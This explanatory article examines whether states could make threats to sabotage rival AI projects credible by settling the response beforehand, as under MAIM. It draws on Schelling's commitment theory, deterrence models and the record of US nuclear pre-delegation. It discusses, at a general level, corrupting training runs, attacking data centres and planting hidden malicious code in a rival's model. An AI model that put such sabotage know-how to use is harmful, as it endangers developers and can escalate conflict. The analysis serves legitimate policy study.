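# Pre-delegated and automatic responses as a way to make threats against AI projects credible

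## Threats against AI projects and why a rival may doubt them

With a pre-delegated or automatic response, a state decides before any crisis how it will respond to a particular act by a rival. It may authorize a commander to act alone, or set up a machine to act once its sensors detect the event. Nuclear powers adopted such arrangements during the Cold War, partly because they feared that an opponent might kill their leaders or cut them off from their forces before anyone could order a response.

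The same method could in principle make a newer kind of threat more credible, that of sabotaging or attacking another state's artificial intelligence (AI) project. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Critics soon objected that a nuclear-armed rival might not believe the threat.

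### How deterrence works

A state deters a rival from an act by threatening a harmful response. The act that the rival must not commit is called a red line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers favour an international halt to the most advanced AI development, lists the conditions for deterrence to succeed. Among them, the rival must believe that the state can carry out the threat and is willing to bear the consequences, and the threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. Credibility here means how likely the rival thinks the state is to carry out the threat.

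Threats can work by denial or by punishment. Denial makes the forbidden act fail, as when a state arms an ally to lower an invader's chance of success. Punishment leaves the act possible but imposes harm that outweighs the gain, as when governments threaten an invader with economic sanctions. Denial is generally considered more stable and less likely to escalate, provided the rival believes the threat. But it has to promise near-certain failure, and as MIRI observes, a threat that merely makes success harder may be too weak to stop a determined state.

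### What MAIM proposes

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out MAIM in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. The three argue that a state with sole control of it could develop weapons fast enough to overpower its rivals and perhaps to undo nuclear deterrence. They also argue that a state that lost control of it would endanger everybody. They expect other powers to see their own survival at stake in both cases and to disable the project before it finishes.

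The United States and China are the states that matter most, and each would hold the other's AI projects at risk. MAIM most clearly forbids an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems fully autonomously research and develop their successors. Hendrycks has described it as a fleet of thousands of AIs doing the research by themselves. He expects this to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it, though critics dispute both how fast it would happen and how clear the line is between an intelligence recursion and other AI research.

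A state would escalate its response in stages. It would begin with covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model), then move to overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival several chances to back down, and lets an attacker who is unsure what will work find out whether harsher measures are necessary. However, the threat changes from denial (disabling the project) to punishment (hitting the rival's other assets) as the response escalates.

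The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could answer a first strike with a devastating second one. But a state carrying out a MAIM threat acts first, against a project that may not have harmed anyone yet, rather than retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their reply to critics, and compare MAIM with American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Leaders who carry out a MAIM threat therefore have to start the hostilities while they still have an intact country to lose. They also have something to gain, since a successful attack removes or postpones the danger, whereas nuclear retaliation cannot bring back the people killed in the first strike. Much of the argument about credibility is over whether the possible loss or the possible gain would matter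 more to a leader deciding whether to attack.

### The doubt about will

A country can deter attacks on its AI projects by threatening to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney make this their main objection to the credibility of threats against AI projects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader would have to consider that possibility before ordering a cyberattack on an American AI project, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. Such a leader might well prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The threat is also less credible because governments treat training AI models as legitimate business and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable, and someone would have to overturn that view in the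 middle of a crisis.

The threatening state would also have poor evidence to act on. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, the American policy research organisation, finds it hard to imagine intelligence on a rival's progress reliable enough to justify starting a war.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each step, with China as the threatening state. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance of Chinese attacks that set American development back by at least six months at about 60 per cent. If those attacks also happened, he thinks it about 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives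 a probability of roughly 25 per cent that all three would happen.

These figures are one analyst's judgements. Delaney multiplies them as though they were largely independent, while noting that China's readiness to attack depends on how it expects Washington to react. They still give a rough idea of how much difference binding the decision in advance could make. He keeps the second figure low partly because starting such attacks may be psychologically and institutionally difficult. If an arrangement removed that difficulty altogether, and the attacks were also sure to work, the product would be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 per cent, with nothing else changed. Other things probably would change, however, because a United States that believed the threat might give way more readily or start burying its data centres.

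### The doubt about capability

MIRI objects that sabotage delays a project without stopping it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could resume from the last sound version. Malicious code can also damage hardware, as the Stuxnet worm did to Iranian uranium centrifuges, but MIRI's analysis estimates that it damaged only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. AI chips are spread across many sites, differ in make and have different operators, who can switch off the power once they see an attack spreading. It would also be hard to hit all the chips with missiles and drones. In the war games that the MIRI essay draws on, the American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept developing AI at a slower pace. MIRI concedes that this is a limited sample.

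If that is right, the threat is much weaker as deterrence by denial. A government that believes world dominance or its own survival is at stake is unlikely to give up its project to avoid a delay of a few months. The deterring state would then have to threaten punishment, meaning attacks on other assets or general war, and it would be even harder to convince a rival that it would follow through. Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion from the number of targets. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents physical attack as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that it could become the only option. If projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would depend solely on the threat of missiles, a situation the paper calls dangerously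 unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that present-day projects are easy to damage. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and in their view powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could defend against these threats only by spending time and money it needs for the race. Delaney adds that an attacker might plant hidden malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the owner afraid to use the model for military work.

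Hendrycks and Khoja also reject MIRI's standard for judging sabotage. They say that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because early, limited attacks show a rival how seriously others take the matter, discourage the riskiest methods and slow the bid for dominance. This fairly answers the charge that delay is worthless, particularly if the time could be used to negotiate, but it does less to answer the doubt about whether states would have the will to act. They do not believe that a state would pursue superintelligence at all costs "if it anticipated the robust response we have described", but the critics question whether a rival would anticipate it. Hendrycks and Khoja rely here on the ladder, where each small attack makes the next more believable, and on their expectation that norms will shift as governments grasp the danger. They also defend some ambiguity about where the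 red line runs, and their approach leaves leaders to decide at every rung whether to act.

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it hard or impossible for a state to back out of a threat later. It can reduce a rival's doubts about whether the state is willing to carry out the threat, but not doubts about whether the state is capable of doing enough damage. For example, even if a machine is certain to launch a cyberattack, the developers may recover from it in a week.

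### Restraint and resilience as alternatives

Several researchers think that making such threats more credible is the wrong aim. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned in an earlier essay that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's laboratories in near-paranoia. Mazarr now proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own AI infrastructure so that an attack would achieve little. His case depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment at which one state could subdue the rest. He allows that the temptation to strike could return if a sharp threshold appeared.

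Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), also written for RAND, likewise puts resilience ahead of winning the race or restricting it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work.) Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect hardening to increase risk, because they think a secretive and heavily protected race would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation.

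Promises of restraint are also hard to believe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them as sovereign states. An aggressive government could make the same promise as a peaceful one and break it once it had the upper hand, because the gains might far exceed any penalty for lying. Patell and Guest think reassurance is much easier when the rival is unsure that such dominance is possible.

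### Four ways to settle the response beforehand

After making an ordinary threat, leaders wait until the rival has done what they warned against before deciding whether and how to respond. Under four other arrangements, they make some or all of that decision earlier. Suppose a state has warned a rival that it will cut the power to a certain data centre if an intelligence recursion begins there, and its intelligence service now reports that one has begun.

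| Arrangement | What happens next | What choice leaders keep |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-delegation | A subordinate commander, who received authority before the crisis to act under stated conditions, judges whether they hold and whether to attack. | They can give their own order or withdraw the authority, if they learn of the report in time. |
| Standing order | An officer confirms that the stated event has occurred and carries out the response that a written instruction already fixes. | They can countermand the instruction before the officer acts. |
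| Semi-automatic response | Machines establish that the conditions hold, and a person takes the last step. | They can tell that person to refuse, or be that person. |
| Automatic response | The system, once somebody has switched it on, cuts the power without a further human decision. | None, unless the designers built in an override, a means for a person to stop or recall the response. |

The rows are ordered roughly from more choice to less. A commander with delegated authority may hesitate for the same reasons as a president, so pre-delegation can move the decision to another person without making the attack certain. A semi-automatic system that leaves the last step to the head of government may give that leader more choice than a standing order would. How much a rival should infer from any of these arrangements depends on who makes the final decision and how free that person is to hold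 back.

### Whether anyone has proposed one

The published proposals come close to pre-delegated or automatic responses but don't include them. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to make clear that destabilizing rival projects "will provoke retaliation", but leaders would still have to decide whether to carry out that threat. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should prepare contingency war plans, but he wants them to give leaders better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's project.

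Explicit discussion of binding commitments concerns the defender. Wildeford and Delaney mention a risky alternative to accepting MAIM, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation against anyone who attacks its AI projects. If a rival had already committed itself to attacking, both sides might then be bound to escalate.

The mechanism most similar to an automatic response is what Patell and Guest call automatic degradation, which penalizes the state that sets it up rather than a rival. To reassure rivals, a state would rig some of its own key assets, such as AI systems or weapons, to lock or break down if credible evidence showed that it had launched a first strike. In their toy example, a switch cuts the power to crucial American military data centres when a detector registers an American first strike. As a partial precedent, they cite the 2015 nuclear agreement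 with Iran, under which a complaint of serious violation started a countdown, after which United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted otherwise. They are unsure whether their own mechanism should include a comparable way to halt the penalty, because it might let a dominant state escape punishment, but a false reading could be disastrous without it. They class the idea as speculative and far outside current policy.

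None of these authors proposes delegating an attack on a rival's AI project in advance to commanders, standing orders or machines, and none reports that a government has done so. Secret orders could exist without appearing in this literature. For now, the case for such an arrangement concerns possible future use and rests on analogy, chiefly with nuclear weapons. In the nuclear case, the trigger is an attack that warning systems can usually detect before it arrives, while AI research can approach the forbidden act gradually.

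## What binding the response in advance changes

The idea that a state can strengthen a threat by giving up some of its own freedom comes mainly from the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) illustrates it with the sale of a house. A buyer values the house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If he merely announces that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has little reason to believe him, since he would still gain by paying $19,000. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

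### Giving up the choice

A state doesn't need to bind itself in advance to a threat it would want to carry out anyway. The difficult threats are those that would hurt both sides. Schelling observes that nobody has an incentive to carry out such a threat, either before the forbidden act or after it. Once the rival has gone ahead, the threat has failed, and carrying it out only adds a further loss. The state may still have good reason to bind itself beforehand, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and a more certain response makes the rival less likely to provoke one. An attack on an AI project is only partly a threat of this kind, since a successful attack would remove or delay the danger, but the reasoning applies well enough when leaders fear the rival's retaliation more than the project.

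Schelling explains the effect of binding with a term from accident law, the "last clear chance". Two cars are heading toward each other. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other sees this, the other has to give way because only he can still prevent the crash. Similarly, a state that had irrevocably switched on a response to an intelligence recursion would leave its rival with the last chance to avoid the attack, by not starting a recursion. This works only if the rival knows about the arrangement.

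In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling describes which threats most need support. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had weighed the decision again the night before. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a policy choice that a government could have made either way. States have sincerely made threats of that sort and then changed their minds when the moment came. A threat to attack a data centre in another country is much more like the threat over Poland than the promise to defend Britain. Schelling also remarks that it does not always help a state to be, or to seem, fully rational and in control of itself. A rival would expect a cool-headed leader to reconsider.

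Schelling knew that binding a response in advance can go wrong. In his 1956 essay, he writes that the threatened side's best defence is to act before anyone makes the threat, or else to commit itself to acting. A threat against someone who is already committed cannot deter him and only makes the mutual damage certain. The same happens when two sides bind themselves at the same moment, each unaware of what the other has done. Timing is a problem for threats against AI projects because a developer can move towards a forbidden kind of research in small steps, and may have taken several before the threatening state finishes building its system.

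### Handing the decision to somebody else

An agent can serve the same purpose as a bet. Schelling's essay mentions negotiators whose instructions nobody can change in time, and insurance companies, which can threaten a lawsuit more believably than a private driver because they have a reputation to protect in later cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) extends the point to war. He reads the American defence treaty with Nationalist China partly as a way of passing the decision to someone whose resolve was less in doubt. He also lists common ways to make a threat believable, including openly delegating authority to a commander "of known motivation" and using thugs and sadists to collect extortion money.

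Schelling works this out in a small numerical game in which the rival moves first and the threatening side responds. He leaves the moves abstract, so the labels in this table are added for illustration. The numbers are his, and higher is better.

| | Threatening side stands firm | Threatening side gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Rival complies | Leader 5, rival 3, agent 2 | Leader 0, rival 4, agent 1 |
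| Rival defies | Leader 0, rival 2, agent 1 | Leader 1, rival 5, agent 0 |

If the leader keeps the decision, he will give way to a rival who defies him, because giving way gets him 1 and standing firm gets him 0. The rival can see this, so he defies the leader and gets 5. If the leader instead hands the decision irreversibly to the agent, who does better by standing firm whatever the rival does, the rival would get only 2 by defying and 3 by complying. The rival therefore complies, and the leader gets 5. Even if the leader has to pay the agent's 2 out of his own winnings, he keeps 3, which is more than the 1 he would get by deciding for himself.

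Delegation makes the threat credible because the agent wants something different from the leader and the leader cannot take the decision back. An officer who dreads nuclear retaliation as much as the president does would give way in the same circumstances. A president who can telephone the officer and call off the attack has not handed over the decision. The rival may also bargain with the agent. In the house sale, the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet.

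A machine avoids some of these problems. In *Delegating Destruction*, a study of automated nuclear threats, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that a computer does not weigh the consequences of carrying out a threat unless it is programmed to. They consider this a stronger form of binding than delegation to officers, who must still decide to launch. But they also note that people have to design the system, turn it on and, if it has an override, refrain from using it. A leader's reluctance can therefore still matter at the start. He may find it easier to switch on a system that he hopes will never act than to order an immediate attack, but if he thinks the rival might go ahead regardless, he has good reason to hesitate over switching it on too.

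### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can convince other states that they are serious. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they back down, usually through the reaction of audiences at home. Or they can sink costs by paying for something beforehand, such as mobilizing troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling that had been common in international relations research.

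An automatic response would require a state both to spend money in advance and to give up its choice over whether to attack. Only the second commits it to attacking, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a state spends ten billion dollars on sensors and cyberweapons aimed at a rival's data centres. The money is gone whether or not the state attacks. The rival can infer that the state cares a good deal about the matter, but the state's leaders are as free to hold back as before. They tie their hands only when they switch the system on and give up the means of switching it off.

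Ordinary hand-tying penalizes a leader for backing down, but he can still choose to back down and accept the penalty. Schelling shows with another numerical game that if the penalty would hurt a player less than carrying out the threat, he will back down anyway and will only have harmed himself by agreeing to it. This is a serious difficulty for threats against a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects. A president who publicly promises to attack and then does not may lose the next election, but he avoids some risk of nuclear war, and it is hard to think of a domestic penalty that would outweigh that risk. This is probably the best argument for having a machine carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who calls giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment perhaps the most extreme form of tying hands.

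Some preparations both sink costs and tie hands. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, models mobilization as one of these. A state has to pay for it whatever happens, and it raises the state's chance of winning a war, which gives the state more reason to fight. Similarly, malicious code planted in a rival's data centres in peacetime would be expensive to put there and would make a later attack more likely to succeed. Slantchev finds that a state can bluff successfully under these conditions, contrary to models that include only one of the two effects. So a rival that found the code could not conclude that its owner would use it.

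### When the threat is enough

A small model helps to show how much binding can achieve. It is purely illustrative, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let G be what the rival gains from an AI project that nobody disturbs, and K what it loses if the other state attacks. Three probabilities, all as the rival sees them, then decide the matter:

- *d*, the chance that the threatening state detects the forbidden work;
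- *e*, the chance that it carries out the response once it has detected the work;
- *a*, the chance that the response stops the project.

The rival suffers an attack with probability *d* × *e*. The attack costs it K, and with probability *a* it also costs it the whole of G. The expected value of going ahead is therefore G − *de*(*a*G + K). If holding back is worth zero, the threat deters the rival when

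*d* × *e* ≥ G / (*a*G + K).

Suppose G = 90 and K = 60. The right-hand side is the threshold that the combined chance of detection and response must reach.

| Who decides | *d* | *e* | *a* | *d* × *e* | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant leader | 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.60 | Rival goes ahead |
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.60 | Rival holds back |
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.86 | Rival holds back, just |
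| Machine | 0.6 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.60 | Rival goes ahead |

In the second row, replacing the hesitant leader with a machine makes the failed threat succeed, but a machine isn't necessary. If the probability of detection is 0.9 and the attack is sure to work, the threat succeeds with any *e* above 0.67. An officer under standing orders would be enough if the rival expected the officer to obey three times out of four.

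When the response is weak, it must be almost certain to be carried out. If the attack has only an even chance of stopping the project, *e* has to exceed 0.95. Even the machine only narrowly succeeds then, and the threat fails again if detection slips from 0.90 to 0.87. If the attack would stop the project only one time in four, the threshold rises to 1.09, which no probability can reach, so the threat fails however reliably the state carries it out. The state would have to raise K, the damage it does, and so rely more on punishment.

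Binding raises only *e*, but the critics of MAIM doubt all three probabilities. Mazarr's complaint about poor intelligence concerns *d*, and MIRI's argument that developers would recover from sabotage concerns *a*. Only the fear of nuclear retaliation, which Wildeford and Delaney stress, concerns *e*. In practice, the quantities also affect one another. A rival that faced an automatic response instead of a hesitant leader would have more reason to hide its project or spread it over many sites. If this lowered the probability of detection from 0.9 to 0.6, the state would be in the last row of the table, where its automatic response does not deter the rival. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make holding back less attractive because the rival might be attacked anyway.

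### Leaders who hesitate and leaders who are dead

The problem discussed so far is that leaders may lose their nerve. In nuclear planning, the more important reason for settling the response in advance has been the fear that leaders would be dead or out of reach. Both problems lower *e* in the model. Suppose one government would certainly retaliate if it survived an attack, but has only a 40 per cent chance of surviving. Another is certain to survive, but has only a 40 per cent chance of giving the order. In both cases *e* is 0.4. A protected bunker with a crew authorized to act in the leaders' place would solve the first government's problem but not the second's.

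The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, could transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once somebody had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether the communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked. The leaders kept their power to decide unless the link was dead, in which case the official received launch authority and could order the launch.

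Later arguments for automation have mostly had the same purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz report that some American analysts want a Dead Hand for the United States, usually arguing that hypersonic and stealthy missiles leave too little time to respond before an attack cripples the command network. They treat the use of automation to make a living leader's threats believable as a separate and largely unexplored question. Some Cold War proposals did address doubts about a leader's will to retaliate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling mentions plans to give European governments their own nuclear weapons because an enemy might expect them to be more resolute than Washington in some crises. But those plans would have given the decision to other living leaders, who would have been defending their own countries.

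Perimeter's sensors were meant to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so the rival would already have started the war. By contrast, a state that disabled a foreign AI project's data centre would be striking first, against a country whose nuclear forces were intact. The attacking state's leaders would be alive and in touch with their forces. They would probably also have time to think, since Hendrycks expects an intelligence recursion to take months. During those months, the rival, their allies or their own intelligence services might tell them something that changed their view of the danger. A system copied from Perimeter would not act while the leaders could still communicate with their forces. To bind them, the designers would have to build a system that carried out the attack even if the leaders no longer wanted it.

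The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that governments will prepare a response when they fear being unable to order it later, but much weaker evidence that they would commit themselves to an attack they might later want to call off.

### A rival that expects to lose everything by waiting

The model assumed that the rival loses nothing by holding back. If it believes that the other side will otherwise build superintelligence first and dominate it, holding back looks like defeat, and some writers doubt that any threat could deter a state in that position. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the idea a mathematical form. Two states are racing to deploy AGI. With probability π it is safe, and the state that deployed it gains a prize worth V. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. If the loser of the race gets nothing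 and the winner has invested I, their expected payoffs are

winner: πV − (1 − π)D − I

loser: −(1 − π)D.

The loser suffers the catastrophe too, so it appears in both lines and cancels out when a state compares winning with losing. The state therefore prefers to deploy first whenever V exceeds I/π, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". For illustration, suppose I is 10, π is one half and D is 100. A state would then race for any prize worth more than 20, although deployment has a negative expected value until the prize reaches 120. Raising D to 1,000 moves the second threshold to 1,020 and leaves the first at 20, so a worse catastrophe does not slow the race.

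Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from striking first survives, so the prospect of a more damaging war does discourage a first strike. The policy version of the argument, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that mutually assured destruction no longer deters anyone. Tan also cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon with a different result, in which both states can settle on safe development if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He attributes the difference to timing, since the players in the RAND model choose before the race begins, while those in his model are already racing.

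The argument has a large gap as an objection to threats of sabotage, because neither state in Tan's model can attack the other's project. Each can only deploy or wait, so nothing can stop a state that decides to race from deploying. The cancellation also depends on both sides suffering the catastrophe whoever causes it, whereas a state can avoid a sabotage attack by holding back. Tan shows that a penalty that falls only on the deploying state does not cancel. His example is money that a developer deposits beforehand and forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system. With the numbers above, a penalty of 100 on the deploying state alone, imposed if the system proves unsafe, would raise the point at which it races from 20 to 120.

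He also warns that a leader who believes losing the race means total defeat may accept even a very large penalty rather than lose, and this applies equally to sabotage. To include this in the deterrence condition, let L be what the rival expects to lose by holding back, and assume it also loses L, on top of the damage K, if an attack stops its project. Then G + L replaces G. If L is 210, the rival has 300 at stake instead of 90. If an attack is certain to stop the project, the threshold is 0.83, and the machine still deters at 0.88. If the attack works only nine times in ten, the threshold rises to 0.91 and the threat fails. With 900 at stake, the threat fails even if the attack is certain to work.

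Such a rival could be deterred, but only with excellent intelligence, sabotage that almost never fails, and a response that the rival regards as practically certain. Few people on either side of the MAIM debate claim that present methods are that good.

It may be easier to make holding back less frightening. Schelling noted that a threatened enemy needs some tolerable way out, and that a threat of massive destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. A state that kept racing for superintelligence while an automatic system stood ready to attack its rival's project would offer no such promise and would keep increasing L. If it restrained its own project as well, L would fall. Tan reaches a similar result by letting the loser share in the prize. Once the shares are equal, neither state gains by being first, and the suicide region disappears.

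The fear of total defeat also affects the state making the threat. Schelling wrote in 1960 that a country close to an "absolutely potent" surprise-attack weapon might do well to renounce it publicly, because an enemy might otherwise strike in desperation while it still could. Leaders that desperate would hardly need an automatic response to make them carry out their threat, and a rival who knew how they felt would put *e* well above 0.4 without one. Binding would make the most difference where the stakes are high enough to justify the threat but not so high that everyone already expects the leaders to carry it out.

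## Giving commanders the authority in advance

From 1956, American presidents authorized a few senior officers to use nuclear weapons in an emergency without a further order. Declassified papers make this the best-documented case of pre-delegation. A government could copy the arrangement for sabotaging AI projects without new technology, since it needs only officers, written conditions and the means to attack.

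### The American instructions

Pre-delegation is much older than nuclear weapons. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), recall that naval commanders once sailed with written orders for when they were out of their governments' reach. Nuclear weapons revived the practice because a surprise attack on Washington might kill the president before he could order retaliation.

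President Eisenhower extended the authority in stages. In April 1956 he approved the use of nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory, and the armed forces put this into effect in December. In May 1957 he approved broader guidelines, which the State Department and the Pentagon spent more than two years turning into detailed instructions. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved the instructions in late 1959 for the heads of the Atlantic Command, the European Command and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers.

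Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. At a 1958 meeting, according to notes published by the National Security Archive, Eisenhower worried that commanders might pass the authority down, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. He didn't want them to do so without his specific approval.

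Kennedy left the instructions in force, and Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. That September, Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, summarized them for him in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. The instructions covered four emergencies.

| Emergency | Duty to consult the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
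| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | He could act alone if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | He could act alone if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Military targets at sea |
| Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States | He had to make every effort to reach the president | The Soviet Union |
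| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | He had to make every effort that did not endanger his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had the most freedom where their weapons would do the least harm to civilians. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious if they would hit only military forces. A state that applied the same rule to AI projects would be more willing to let an officer corrupt a training run than fire missiles at a data centre.

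The Atlantic commander's instructions, published by the Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, spelled out the duty to consult. He had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them all. He could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communication was impossible. Eisenhower had insisted that a commander must know that a nuclear attack had in fact happened. Silence is weaker proof than that, although the passages that remain secret may contain further checks. Silence would be useless as a condition for AI sabotage, because an officer who cannot reach his own capital has learned nothing about what a rival's laboratory is doing.

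The authority was also temporary, lapsing as soon as the commander could contact the president or a successor. Commanders had to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. An early draft of the guidelines, summarized in President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited each use to the necessary weapons and military targets and required an immediate report to the president.

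### Why presidents accepted it, and what they feared

The alternatives to pre-delegation had serious faults. The law passes the presidency to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House and others on a list, but a nuclear attack might kill most of them. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of the survivors would know the war plans well enough to manage a nuclear war. Letting command pass automatically down the military hierarchy would be legally doubtful, and communications lines that could survive any attack would be extremely expensive. A commander with written authority acts on an order that the president has already given. The arrangement costs almost nothing, and the president can resume control once the lines are working.

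The officials involved were still uneasy. Eisenhower went through the drafts himself to make sure that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", according to Burr (2001), who edited the documents for the National Security Archive. At a June 1958 meeting, he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected the instructions to leak to allied governments, which might then restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or try to expel American forces.

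Burr also points out that, apart from the reference to missiles, the conditions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc troops had overrun American units in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations, but he tolerated the risk because he thought the Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction.

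Bundy objected to pre-delegation when he first encountered it, in January 1961. He warned Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the president. Two years later, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. He concluded that pre-delegation was not in the American interest and that only the president should decide. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions. The problem that the instructions solved still existed, and he seems to have had no better solution.

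### Instructions that nobody updated

By 1968 the instructions had the code name Furtherance. At a meeting on 14 October, Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told Johnson that the instructions required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if either attacked while the president was dead or missing. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) explains that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

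Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changes, and he approved them the next day. Commanders could now direct a limited response at the country responsible, and they were to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, told the president that the old arrangement "was dangerous".

Clifford's account is hard to reconcile with Bundy's. In 1964 Bundy had told Johnson that the United States would retaliate against the Soviet Union if attacked, and that an assault on forces abroad did not justify attacking Soviet territory. He did not mention China. Much of the 1964 text is still secret, so historians cannot yet tell whether Bundy simplified the instructions or Clifford was describing a different part of the plans. Either way, Johnson had been in charge of these orders for more than four years before his advisers told him they were dangerous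 and needed changing.

The delay is odd because planners had already revised the main war plan in the early 1960s so that a president could spare individual countries, including China. Burr infers that nobody had made the same change to Furtherance. Orders that few people are allowed to read and nobody expects to use can easily fall out of date. This would be a greater danger with AI projects, because a condition that refers to a particular data centre or a certain amount of computing power could be obsolete within months.

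The record after 1968 is less clear. Feaver and Geers cite a report that in 1976 the United States planned to revoke some or all of the authority, but the National Security Archive cites studies by Bruce Blair indicating that pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. When the first documents came out in 1998, the *Los Angeles Times* article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements of pre-delegation still existed. Burr wrote in 2012 that the public still did not know whether it survived in some form.

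### Always, never and the locks

The political scientist Peter Feaver coined the usual name for the underlying problem, the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons to always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and to never go off otherwise. Many measures that help with one aim harm the other. If commanders can fire on their own, an enemy gains less by killing the president, but an accident or an unauthorized launch becomes more likely. Feaver and Geers add a third aim, strict civilian control, which pre-delegation also makes harder to maintain.

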